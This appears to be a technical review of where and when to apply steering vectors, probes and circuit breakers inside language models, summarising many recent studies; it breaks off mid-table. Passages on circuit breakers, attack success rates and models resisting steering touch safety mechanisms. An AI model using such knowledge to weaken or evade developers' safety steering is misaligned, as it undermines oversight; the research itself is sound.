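# Timing and Placement of Inference-Time Interventions in Language Models

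## Layers, token positions and the three tools

Inference-time interventions read or change a language model's activations, the temporary values it computes from a particular input, while it runs. Training instead changes the model's weights, the fixed numbers it has learned from data. Three tools make up most of the field. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations to push the model towards or away from a behaviour. A probe is a small classifier that scores activations for a property such as harmfulness. A circuit breaker interrupts a harmful answer as it forms.

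Anyone using one of these tools has to choose the layers and token positions where it acts. A model has dozens of layers, a single exchange may run to thousands of tokens, and the tool could act at any combination of the two. A poor choice can have no effect or turn the output into nonsense. The tools also need access to the model's internals, which commercial interfaces generally do not give, as Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) noted in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, so most of the experiments use fairly small models whose weights are public.

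### How a language model processes text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model used throughout this literature, has 32 layers, and Alibaba's Qwen-1.5-14B has 40.

A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It reads the current value, computes something from it and adds the result back. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, a view of the model that they usually trace to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. If h is the vector of one token, each layer makes two additions:

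u = h + Attention(h of this token and of all earlier tokens)

next h = u + MLP(u)

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token separately. Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. It computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token it may draw on. The match between the query and each key sets the weight of the corresponding value, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Each layer has several attention heads, which run this computation in parallel. In the models discussed here, attention is causal, meaning a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

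The last token's vector can therefore hold information about the whole text before it. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) gives this as the reason for recording activations there.

A language model produces an answer in two phases, prefill and decode (*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems*, 2025). During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, feeding each new token back in as input. To avoid repeating work, the model stores the keys and values of every token it has processed, and each new token attends to that store. An edit to a prompt token's vector during prefill therefore still affects decoding, because the keys and values that later layers compute from the edited vector stay in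 the store for the rest of the answer.

### Steering, probing and breaking the circuit

Steering adds a vector to an activation:

h′ = h + α·v

Here h is the activation at one layer and one token position, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the behaviour. The formula omits the layer and token indices on h, which Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) write out in *Where to Steer*.

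The commonest way to obtain v is the difference in means. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, start from multiple-choice questions, for instance whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. They run the model twice on each question, once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour at the end and once with the other letter. They record the activation at the letter, subtract, and average over all N questions:

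v = (1/N) Σ [h(question, answer with the behaviour) − h(question, answer without it)]

Since the two texts differ only in the final letter, most of what is unrelated to the behaviour cancels out. The vector could still encode the letters themselves, so Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised which letter stood for the behaviour.

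Turner and colleagues point out that adding numbers to a half-understood memory location would wreck most computer programs, so it is not obvious that adding a vector to a model's activations should work. Their explanation is that a model represents many features of a text as directions in activation space, so moving along a direction strengthens the feature. However, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that in a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can be mutually perpendicular. If a model has more concepts than dimensions, some must overlap, and pushing along one also affects the concepts that overlap with it. We should therefore expect some side effects even from a well-made vector.

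A linear probe computes a score from an activation:

score = w·h + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high for examples with the property and low for the rest, and the user picks a threshold above which the probe flags an example. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained one probe (without the constant) for every attention head of LLaMA-7B to tell true from false answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Accuracy was close to 50%, the level of guessing, for many heads, but reached 83.3% for the best one, in the 14th layer. Placement therefore matters for probes as well as for steering. A probe doesn't change the model's output by itself, so it becomes an intervention only when its score triggers some action.

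A circuit breaker is a safeguard that acts on a model's activations to interrupt harmful generation. Developers usually train the model in advance to scramble the activations that would otherwise lead to a harmful answer.

Circuit breakers are trained into the model before deployment, using a loss function that turns harmful activations away from their original direction. They belong with the other two inference-time tools because they take effect during generation, at particular layers and tokens. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, applied the training at layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then supplied the opening words of a harmful answer and compared the activations with those of the original model. The activations still matched at layer 5 but diverged sharply from layer 10 onward, before the model had generated a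 word of its own. They also built a variant that leaves the weights unchanged. In this variant, a probe scores every generated token, and a refusal message replaces the answer once the probe flags one.

Most of this toolkit dates from 2023 and 2024. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2020 system that used a classifier to nudge activations and a 2022 method that searched for steering vectors by gradient descent, with a new optimisation for each vector. In June 2023 Li and colleagues shifted the output of selected attention heads at every generated token, which raised the share of truthful answers from Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. In August Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which takes the difference between the activations for two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and adds it at the front of the user's prompt. In October *Representation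 Engineering*, by Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), named the wider field and divided it into reading representations and controlling them. In December Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, which uses hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one and adds the vector at every position after the prompt. Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in June 2024. These early methods already differed in placement, with some edits made at the start of the prompt and others throughout the answer.

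### How one edit spreads

Suppose a model with 32 layers processes a 12-token prompt, and someone adds a steering vector once, at token 12, after layer 15.

The edit doesn't affect the outputs of layers 1 to 15 at token 12, because those layers have already run. Layers 16 to 32 at that token all work from a shifted vector. The model picks token 13, the first token of the answer, from the output of layer 32 at token 12, so the edit can change the answer from its first word. Tokens 1 to 11 stay the same at every layer, because causal attention never carries information from later tokens to earlier ones.

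The effect at token 13 depends on whether the edit changed the model's choice of token. If it didn't, layers 1 to 15 compute what they would have computed without the edit, because their inputs are unchanged. The computation changes from layer 16 onwards, where attention at token 13 uses keys and values derived from the edited vector. If the edit did change the choice, a different vector enters layer 1 and the computation differs in all 32 layers. It also differs in all 32 layers at every later token, because even layer 1 now attends to a different token 13.

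| Token position | Layers 1–15 | Layers 16–32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 12, where the edit happens | unchanged | changed |
| 13 onwards, while the generated tokens stay the same | unchanged | changed |
| From the first generated token that differs | changed | changed |

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes the same pattern as a vertical spread through later layers and a horizontal spread into future tokens, and warns that repeated edits can amplify one another in both directions. A single edit can redirect a whole answer. In one example from *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last prompt token of a request for instructions to synthesise a dangerous drug. The model generated "Sorry" and continued refusing with no further intervention. Their experiments cannot show whether the altered activations sustain the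 refusal or whether the word "Sorry" is sufficient because it makes a refusal the natural continuation.

The example also shows why "where" and "when" are separate choices. The layer determines how much computation can still act on the edit, while the token position determines which words the edit can influence and by what route. If the edit moves to layer 28 but stays at token 12, it can still affect the first word of the answer, but only four layers remain to process it, and later tokens can pick it up through attention only in those four. If the edit stays at layer 15 but moves back to token 5, seventeen layers remain, but it can influence the first word only to the extent that later tokens attend to token 5. An edit that starts at token 13 cannot affect the first word, whichever layer it uses.

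Strength depends on both. Gao and colleagues looked for the steering factor at which most outputs started to become corrupted or incoherent, and found that it varied widely with the tokens they steered:

| Tokens steered | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

A steering factor of 20 is tolerable on the last prompt token but ruins the output when applied to the whole prompt. These upper limits are rough. The outputs were at most 32 tokens long, so the high tolerance for steering every generated token may not hold for longer answers.

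Zhu and Zhu provide part of the explanation by comparing an edit of strength λ at several positions with a stronger edit at only one of them. To produce roughly the same output from an attention head, the single edit needs a strength of λ times the head's total attention to all the steered positions, divided by its attention to the one. If a head attends equally to our 12 prompt tokens, an edit to token 12 alone must be 12 times as strong as an edit to all of them. The match is approximate because the edit also changes the attention weights, and matching a head's output doesn't guarantee the same behaviour from the whole model.

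The appropriate strength also depends on the layer, because the scales of v and h differ between layers. The same α can change the activations slightly at one layer and drastically at another. Li and colleagues deal with this by multiplying each direction by the standard deviation of the activations along it, so that α is measured in standard deviations. Turner and colleagues searched over layers and strengths together. A layer sweep, which applies the same intervention at each layer in turn, is harder to interpret if it uses a single strength, since the layer with the best result may just be the one that strength suits.

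### Measures

Tan and colleagues use steerability to measure how readily a model responds to a steering vector. For each multiple-choice question, they take the logits of the two answers (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities) and subtract the other answer's logit from the target answer's. They average this difference over the questions at seven steering strengths α from −1.5 to 1.5, then fit a straight line whose slope is the steerability. With a slope of 2, raising α from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of the target answer by e², or about 7.4. A negative slope means that the vector makes the target answer less likely.

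The average can hide inputs that move in the wrong direction. Tan and colleagues found that these made up almost half the inputs in many of their datasets with low steerability, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) accordingly reports their share next to the slope. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) raises the problem that when the slope falls in a new setting, the vector may no longer be able to produce the behaviour, or it may only need a larger multiplier. A slope over such a narrow range cannot distinguish the two. The slope also does not measure the quality of free text, which Panickssery and colleagues found to deteriorate at large multipliers. Gao and colleagues define steerability as the rise in the share of outputs that express a concept, per unit of vector length, so their figures are not comparable with the others.

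The main measure for safeguards is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfills under a given test. Because a model that refused everything would score zero, over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, must also be measured. In the circuit-breaker experiments of Zou and colleagues, the average attack success rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct over five test settings fell from 32.6% to 3.1%, while over-refusal on a set of ordinary user conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

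Comparing layers between models of different sizes requires relative depth, a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Tan and colleagues chose layer 13 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. These layers have relative depths of 0.41 and 0.53, so both are near the middle of their networks, with Qwen's somewhat deeper.

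## Which activations a steering direction should be built from

Researchers can record the activations for a steering vector at one token position and add the vector at another. Tan and colleagues, for example, record activations at the letter of a multiple-choice answer but add the vector at the last token of a new prompt. The layers can also differ. When a vector fails, the cause may be where researchers added it or which activations they built it from.

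### Changing only the source

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, studied the recording step on its own. They call it activation source selection and divide it into the source context, which is the text the model reads during recording, and the readout policy, which picks one token position or averages over several.

The experiments covered three instruction-tuned models and 20 targets in four families. Eleven targets were ordinary things to mention in an answer, such as dogs or coffee, and seven were moods or styles, such as anger or heavy use of emoji. The other two were refusing every question and giving nonsensical answers. The steered models answered generic questions such as "What supports creativity?", and a judge model decided whether each answer showed the target and was still readable, so "cat cat cat" counted as a failure. Every vector was built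 from 16 source prompts and added in the same way, during generation only. The score for each source was the best found across recording layers, steering layers and strengths.

For the emoji target, a prompt-only source contains an instruction to use many emoji, followed by a question. A prompt-and-answer source adds an answer full of emoji, and an answer-only source contains just that answer.

| Source context | Readout | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
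|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | last token | 33.6% | 50.6% | 58.6% | 47.6% |
| Prompt only | mean | 16.4% | 40.0% | 43.5% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | last token | 6.0% | 21.0% | 47.3% | 24.8% |
| Prompt and answer | mean | 23.1% | 52.7% | 52.1% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | last token | 7.8% | 24.1% | 33.0% | 21.6% |
| Answer only | mean | 11.9% | 19.3% | 28.1% | 19.8% |

Steering directions built from text that consists entirely of the desired behaviour performed worst on average, although averaging activations over such text is a common method. Directions built from the last token of a prompt with no answer performed more than twice as well.

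Keeping the best score from a large search inflates every source's result, so Ye and colleagues also chose the layers and strength on one set of questions and tested on another. The last prompt token still beat the answer-only mean by 20 percentage points on Llama, 29 on Qwen and 28 on Gemma. The absolute rates are much less reliable. When a second judge model rescored outputs from six of the sources, the answer-only mean was still the weakest, but its score on Llama rose from 11.9% to 58.9%.

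The averages also combine up to five methods of turning activations into a vector, and the best source depends on the method. With difference in means on Gemma, the last prompt token and the prompt-and-answer mean scored nearly the same, at 76.7% and 78.6%. The last prompt token led overall on Gemma because of two other methods. One takes the direction along which the activations vary most, and the other picks features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into separate features. When the researchers averaged the positive activations and subtracted nothing, the last prompt token was the worst of the six sources, at 20.6%. For difference in means, these figures give good reason to avoid answer-only means (32.4%) but little reason to stop averaging over the prompt and answer.

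### Boundary states

Ye and colleagues explain the pattern by what the model is doing at the recorded token. Let p be a text that stops just before the behaviour, and a the continuation that shows it. They distinguish two kinds of activation:

boundary state = h at the last token of p, before any of a

trace state = h at the k-th token of a, after the behaviour has appeared

A trace state can record that the word "dog" has occurred without helping the model mention dogs again. At a boundary, the model chooses its next word from the boundary token's vector, so whatever makes "dog" likely has to reach that vector by the final layer.

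To test this, they wrote prompts that break off just before the target, such as "Mornings feel easier when I see my". They preceded each unfinished sentence with an instruction to talk about dogs, three completed examples, or both. With both, the last token gave the best results of any source compared: 38.9% on Llama, 64.0% on Qwen and 62.5% on Gemma. The instruction alone gave 33.8%, 55.5% and 55.7%. The examples alone gave 16.0%, 20.1% and 28.1%, hardly better than the answer-only mean on Qwen and no better on Gemma.

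The theory doesn't easily explain that last result, because those prompts also stop right before the behaviour. Ye and colleagues suggest that examples alone may not reliably bring the model to the point of producing it. If so, a prompt can stop just before the behaviour in the text without the model being about to produce it. A simpler possible explanation is that much of the effect comes from the explicit instruction, since all the strong prompt-only sources contain one and the answer-only sources do not.

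A further experiment is evidence against that explanation. The tokens of an angry answer both show the behaviour and prepare more of it, whereas a task like giving the opposite of "big" is complete once "small" appears. Across 16 tasks of this second kind, vectors recorded just before the answer steered far better than averages over text that included it. Vectors from prompts with examples but no instruction also worked on these tasks. However, the comparison changed more than the timing, because the text that included the answer had no instruction or examples before the question, and its activations were averaged instead of taken from the last token.

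The same reasoning would explain why prompt-and-answer averages often work: some of the averaged tokens are themselves about to continue the behaviour. Ye and colleagues estimated a direction u from boundary states and removed it from the answer-based vectors:

v_ablated = v − (v·u / ‖u‖²) u

Success with the prompt-and-answer mean fell from 52.1% to 30.5% on Gemma, from 52.7% to 33.4% on Qwen and from 23.1% to 14.9% on Llama, which is about 60% of the original rate. This result fits the boundary account but doesn't rule out others, because removing a direction that produces a behaviour would probably weaken any vector for that behaviour.

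Even with a boundary in the right place, the choice of token is delicate. Chat models insert formatting tokens between the user's text and the reply. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, compared the last four of these in Llama-3.1-8B on 512 concepts, keeping the rest of the extraction method fixed:

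| Token recorded | Fears | Personas | Moods | Average of five classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker opening the reply's header | 74.5% | 46.4% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3% | 24.7% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Marker closing the header | 10.3% | 62.5% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Newline, the final token | 12.1% | 33.4% | 96.9% | 39.9% |

The final token is strictly the boundary, but a token three places earlier did better on average and six times better for fears. The paper's own method instead chooses a token at each layer, recording the activation at the one that attends most to the words that introduce the concept, and it reached 78.2%.

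For some traits, a direction built from the last token may not work. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that vectors for the Big Five personality traits did not reliably steer forced-choice answers when built from the last prompt token, and worked best when built from the mean activation over the input prompt.

### Tail subtraction

A boundary state contains more than the coming behaviour. It also reflects the chat formatting, the user's question and the unfinished sentence. Ye and colleagues remove this shared material with a method they call tail subtraction:

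1. Write a full prompt with an instruction to mention dogs, three examples and a final question whose answer breaks off at "During the week, I feel less stressed with my".
2. Run the model on it and record the activation at the last token.
3. Delete the instruction and the examples, leaving only the tail, which is the final question and the unfinished answer. Run the model again and record at the same word.
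4. Subtract the second activation from the first, and average the differences over all N prompts.

v = (1/N) Σ [h(full prompt) − h(its tail)]

Both texts end in exactly the same words, so the subtraction removes most of what those words contribute by themselves. An ordinary contrast uses a neutral prompt with a different question and a different unfinished sentence, so the local content cancels only roughly, through averaging. The table gives the success rates when the vector is a plain average:

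| Model | Nothing subtracted | Neutral prompts subtracted | Tails subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.8% | 60.1% | 86.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 34.8% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 72.5% |

Tail subtraction also came first on all three models when the researchers took the main direction of variation instead of the average.

The reason for the gain is less certain than the gain. Full and tail activations were very similar on Qwen (a cosine of 0.82, where 1 means the same direction) and Gemma (0.77), and less so on Llama (0.55). Qwen gained least over the neutral contrast in the table, although it should have gained most if shared material were the whole problem. The method also leaves in everything the deleted context contributed, including any general effect of having an instruction and examples. A neutral prompt with its own instruction and examples would cancel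 more of that effect.

### What multiple-choice pairs capture

Subtracting activations from multiple-choice pairs that differ only in the final letter gives a vector that represents the difference between having picked one option and having picked the other. The behaviour in this format is picking a letter, so the same direction doesn't necessarily describe the behaviour when the model writes whole sentences. Recording one token earlier, at the last prompt token, captures a boundary state but doesn't solve the problem, because the activation there is preparing the model's next token, "A" or "B".

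Small errors in position also matter. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) first recorded activations at fixed positions, which often captured padding or the end-of-text token, and then moved the readout to the closing parenthesis after the letter.

Multiple-choice steering vectors can avoid encoding the answer letter, at least in later layers. In *AmbiSteer*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) built such vectors to make vision-language models ask for clarification, or list the possible answers, when a question about an image is ambiguous. The activations separated A from B well in early layers. But when they used the vectors as probes in layers 20 to 24, where they steered, the vectors identified the letter only at chance (50.2% at most) and told the two behaviours apart with at least 99.2% accuracy.

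Riedler and colleagues also compared the multiple-choice vectors with vectors built from free-form answers, which differ in length and wording as well as behaviour. The multiple-choice vectors worked more consistently across models, even though free-form answers are closer to the eventual use. However, the researchers had chosen the steering layers using the multiple-choice vectors and reused those layers for the free-form ones, which may have favoured the multiple-choice vectors.

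A vector can also pick up the model's own preference among the answers. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a vector by subtracting activations at the end of wrong answers from those at the end of correct ones, then used it to steer Gemma-3-4B on questions about social bias and safety. The vector helped the correct answer more when the model already favoured it, but helped the wrong answer more when the model favoured that one. It seems to have strengthened whichever answer was already likelier, which would be easy to miss on a test set where the model is usually right.

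A control direction can show whether a steering vector captures more than the format of its prompts. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) includes a direction built only from the contrast between rating-scale wording and ordinary prose, with neutral content. That direction did not change the model's behaviour in a card task, so a vector that does change it must contain something besides the questionnaire format.

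A more direct check is to steer free text. Raj (2026) did this for sycophancy, refusal and hallucination in *How Far Can You Steer?* and found that multiple-choice vectors transferred unevenly. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) also warn that conclusions from single-letter answers may not hold for longer ones. For open-ended behaviour, they use three other sources of activations instead of answer letters: the last prompt token of the same request under system prompts asking for the behaviour and its opposite, the last token of the full response, and the mean over the full response.

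Vectors built from free text also depend on the kind of text used. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), persona vectors built from descriptions, dialogues and narratives had pairwise cosine similarities below 0.5. On Apertus-8B, the vector with the largest effect on each kind of evaluation prompt was the one built from the matching kind of text, although results varied widely between prompts. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports significant losses when vectors built from prompts designed to elicit a style were applied to summaries and emails.

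### Long reasoning and agents

Ye and colleagues used only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and did not test long contexts or multi-turn conversations. The evidence on longer tasks comes from separate studies of narrower questions.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons a line of thought and tries another. Their steering vectors worked best when built from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the preceding sentence, and less well when built from activations at the event itself. This supports recording activations before the behaviour, but not at the last token before it. The study covered one model and measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", which random noise in the activations also made more frequent.

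One point in a chain of reasoning can also involve several distinct signals, so finding the right moment doesn't determine which contrast to use. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines the moments when a model proposes an answer partway through its reasoning, using one direction for confidence and another for commitment to the answer. The two directions were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.028. The confidence direction could change the probability of backtracking, but the commitment direction could not effectively steer the confidence the model expressed in words.

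In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) built a vector from activations at the last prompt token of paired coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss". In Qwen3-8B, adding the vector made the model call a tool on every held-out "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it stopped every call on the held-out "write" prompts. They then used the same vector in customer-service interactions of 5,385 to 15,690 tokens with 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of tool calls, and adding it triggered calls on 70.0% of turns where the model would have replied in text. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

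A boundary direction built from short prompts can thus keep much of its effect in a long interaction. Gong and colleagues carried only this vector over to the long interactions, so we don't know whether a direction from another source would work better there. Tool calling is also an unusually convenient case, because the first token the model generates determines whether it calls a tool. Behavior that develops over many steps, such as gradual drift from the user's instructions, has no single token just before it, and the boundary account doesn't yet include a rule for where to record activations for it.

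## How the layer changes the effect of steering

After building a steering vector, researchers must choose which layer to apply it to. The usual advice is to steer near the middle of the network, as Tan and colleagues did. Researchers have good reasons to avoid the earliest and latest layers, but the evidence from layer sweeps for any particular layer in between is much weaker.

### Why depth matters

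The effect of an edit depends partly on what the model has computed by that layer. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), researchers told a model not to use a certain word, then replaced the residual stream at one token position with its value from a run without the instruction. At layers 0 to 17, the swap changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. That position did not yet carry the instruction's effect, and later layers could still read the instruction from other tokens. At layer 27, the last one, the swap raised the word's probability by 0.38 in cases where the model had obeyed. An edit to an early layer may therefore have little effect if it targets something the model computes later.

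An edit also needs later layers to turn it into behaviour. After the final layer, the model only multiplies the activation by a matrix W to get a score for each possible next token. Leaving out a normalisation step, a vector added there has this effect:

W(h + α·v) = W·h + α·W·v

The second term is the same for every text, so the vector always favours the same tokens. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to improve its mathematics. The vector's largest effect was to make answers begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

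Later layers can undo an edit as well as use it. Researchers speak of self-repair, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) defines as later components compensating when someone disables earlier ones. Added vectors seem to meet a similar response. For *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), researchers ran a model with and without an added vector v, and measured how much of the difference still pointed along v at each later layer:

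projection = (h_with − h_without)·v / ‖v‖

The paper gives two reasons why vectors added in late layers fail to influence the output. The more convincing one is that too little computation remains to process the edit. The other is that the projection decayed exponentially with depth. This second reason is odd because a late edit passes through the fewest layers that could weaken it. A shrinking projection also doesn't prove that an edit has stopped working, since later layers may have converted it into a different direction.

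An early edit thus leaves more layers that can use or undo it, and it may come before the model has computed the relevant property. Steering the middle layers is a compromise. *Steering by Influence* (2026) follows the usual reasoning in hypothesizing that steering these layers more strongly should disrupt the model less, because it leaves alone the early layers that interpret tokens and the late layers that reconstruct them. In support, the paper reports that its influence scores, which it uses to find examples relevant to a concept, were concentrated in the middle layers, but this does not test steering at different depths.

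### What layer sweeps find

Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago (2026), in *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, recorded a prediction before running their sweep. They steered a 32-layer cybersecurity model with a vector for calmness and counted how many of 171 hacking subtasks it solved. They expected a single peak near layer 21, their default. The table gives the change from the unsteered model, averaged over repeated runs with different random seeds:

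| Layer | Relative depth | Change (percentage points) | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.38 | +0.6 | 10 |
| 15 | 0.47 | +2.3 | 10 |
| 18 | 0.56 | +0.5 | 10 |
| 21 | 0.66 | +2.1 | 10 |
| 24 | 0.75 | +1.3 | 10 |
| 27 | 0.84 | −0.1 | 3 |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues read this as a broad middle band instead of one best layer. The data are compatible with that reading, but every 95% confidence interval from layer 12 to layer 24 includes zero, so the vector may also have no effect at any layer. The unsteered model's score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across seeds. If the steered runs varied about as much, the difference between layers 15 and 18 is less than two standard errors, and the dip at layer 18 is probably noise.

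The sweep still shows that sweeps with fewer seeds can mislead. At layer 15, the gain was 3.4 points with three seeds and 2.3 with ten. At layer 21, it was 6.4 points with one seed, 2.9 with three, 1.4 with five and 2.1 with ten. A sweep that runs each layer once will nearly always show a peak, and the top layer's gain will tend to be inflated by chance.

Other sweeps place the best layer in different parts of the network for different behaviours. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports the best layer for four tasks in three models, using vectors restricted to directions of low curvature. In brackets is the anti-steer rate, the share of inputs that moved the wrong way at that layer:

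| Task | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 21 (0%) | 16 (50%) | 15 (47%) |
| Sycophancy | 14 (50%) | 14 (25%) | 19 (59%) |
| Toxicity | 10 (36%) | 20 (63%) | 21 (66%) |
| Refusal | 20 (71%) | 10 (31%) | 8 (25%) |

The paper concludes that the best layer varies systematically by task, because different concepts become separable from surface features at different depths. The table is better evidence that the best layer varies than that it varies systematically. For refusal, the best layer is 20 in one model and 8 in another. In six of the twelve cells, steering moved at least half of the inputs in the wrong direction even at the best layer, so the position of that layer is little evidence of where to apply a vector that works.

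If the useful layers do vary by concept, an experiment that uses one middle layer for every concept will underestimate how well steering works. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) argues that a concept can look unreliable to steer when a strong intervention exists at a layer nobody tried. The obvious remedy is to sweep every layer at several strengths, which took Hundia and colleagues 110 steered runs for each behaviour and model. The number of runs required is the main reason for the interest in layer selectors.

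### Edits that fade

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and rate, sentence by sentence, how happy or sad the story was. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the activations, then used the probes' weights as steering vectors. When they steered towards happiness at layer 8 only, probes at later layers showed the shift vanishing within a few layers, and the model's ratings did not change. When they steered at every layer from 7 to 14, the shift lasted until the output.

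Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair. However, eight edits make a larger total change than one, so the comparison doesn't show whether the edit survived because it was spread out or because it was larger. The type of vector also mattered, since difference-in-means vectors worked at a single layer in the same model. A plausible explanation is that a probe finds whatever direction best predicts the rating, which later layers may use little. A difference in means includes everything that differs between the two sets of examples, so it is more likely to include something later layers do use.

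*CircuitSteer* (2026) makes repeated edits by adding a separate vector at each of several successive layers. It builds each vector from the sparse-autoencoder features it has identified at that layer. The stated purpose is to stop the residual stream from drifting back between edits.

The strength of an edit also affects whether its effect lasts into later layers. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over many steps instead of writing one token after another. It edited layer 6 to change the model's internal estimate of how far the refinement had progressed. By the final layers, probes gave almost the same reading as in an unedited run. When the edit pushed the estimate to an extreme value, part of the shift remained even in the deeper layers. A null result at an early layer may therefore mean that the edit was too weak for that layer,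 although a stronger one risks damaging the text.

### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A model can also recover from steering over many tokens, as it writes its response. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, and boosted an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature at every generated token. When they boosted a feature for body positions, Llama-3.3-70B began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sound explanation of probability, although the steering was still on.

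Such recoveries were uncommon. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers and did better than its first attempt in 3.8%, while the four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. No model restarted in any of the 7,892 answers without steering. These counts include only explicit restarts, so they miss any silent recovery. Recovery was most frequent at moderate steering strengths. Stronger steering reduced the answers to repetition, and the model no longer corrected them.

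A model can restart its answer without detecting the edit in its activations, because reading the off-topic words already in its answer is enough. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the opening of an off-topic answer and let it continue. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. On-topic text accounts for only about half of the improvement after a restart. On a relevance scale, steered text scored 8.7 with nothing before it, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of the same length as the correction, and 54.5 when it was the model's own correction. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced restarts by a quarter, while switching off random features did not, so some internal mechanism probably contributes.

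The choice of layer complicates the comparison between models. The features for Llama-3.3-70B came from an autoencoder trained on layer 50 of 80, but McKenzie and colleagues added them at layer 33 because the results there were better and the resistance was easier to interpret. They suggest that an earlier edit leaves more layers to process and correct it. They warn that choosing the layer after seeing which results were favourable could introduce bias, although they chose it before the main experiments that switched features off. For Gemma-2-27B, they tested layers 22 and 34 and kept layer 22 because it produced more resistance.

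The steering layer was at a relative depth of 0.41 in the most resistant model and 0.48 to 0.62 in the other four, so some of the difference in resistance between models may come from the choice of layer. The mismatch between layers 50 and 33 is a less likely cause, because vectors taken from layer 33 using random Wikipedia titles produced nearly the same recovery rate (3.6%).

Resistance could protect a model from someone who tampers with its activations, but it could also weaken steering that a developer uses for safety. Resistance is also easy to increase. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track whenever its answer went off-topic raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%.

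### A task where deeper edits work better

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, obtained a result that seems to contradict the middle-layer advice. They studied why models respond differently to two prompts with the same meaning. They ran the model on prompt A, overwrote its activation at one layer with the activation from prompt B, and let the remaining layers finish. They then compared the log probability of the correct answer with the one the model gives for prompt B. For Qwen1.5-4B on a set of science questions, the average gap was:

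| Where they overwrote the activation | Gap in log probability |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 |
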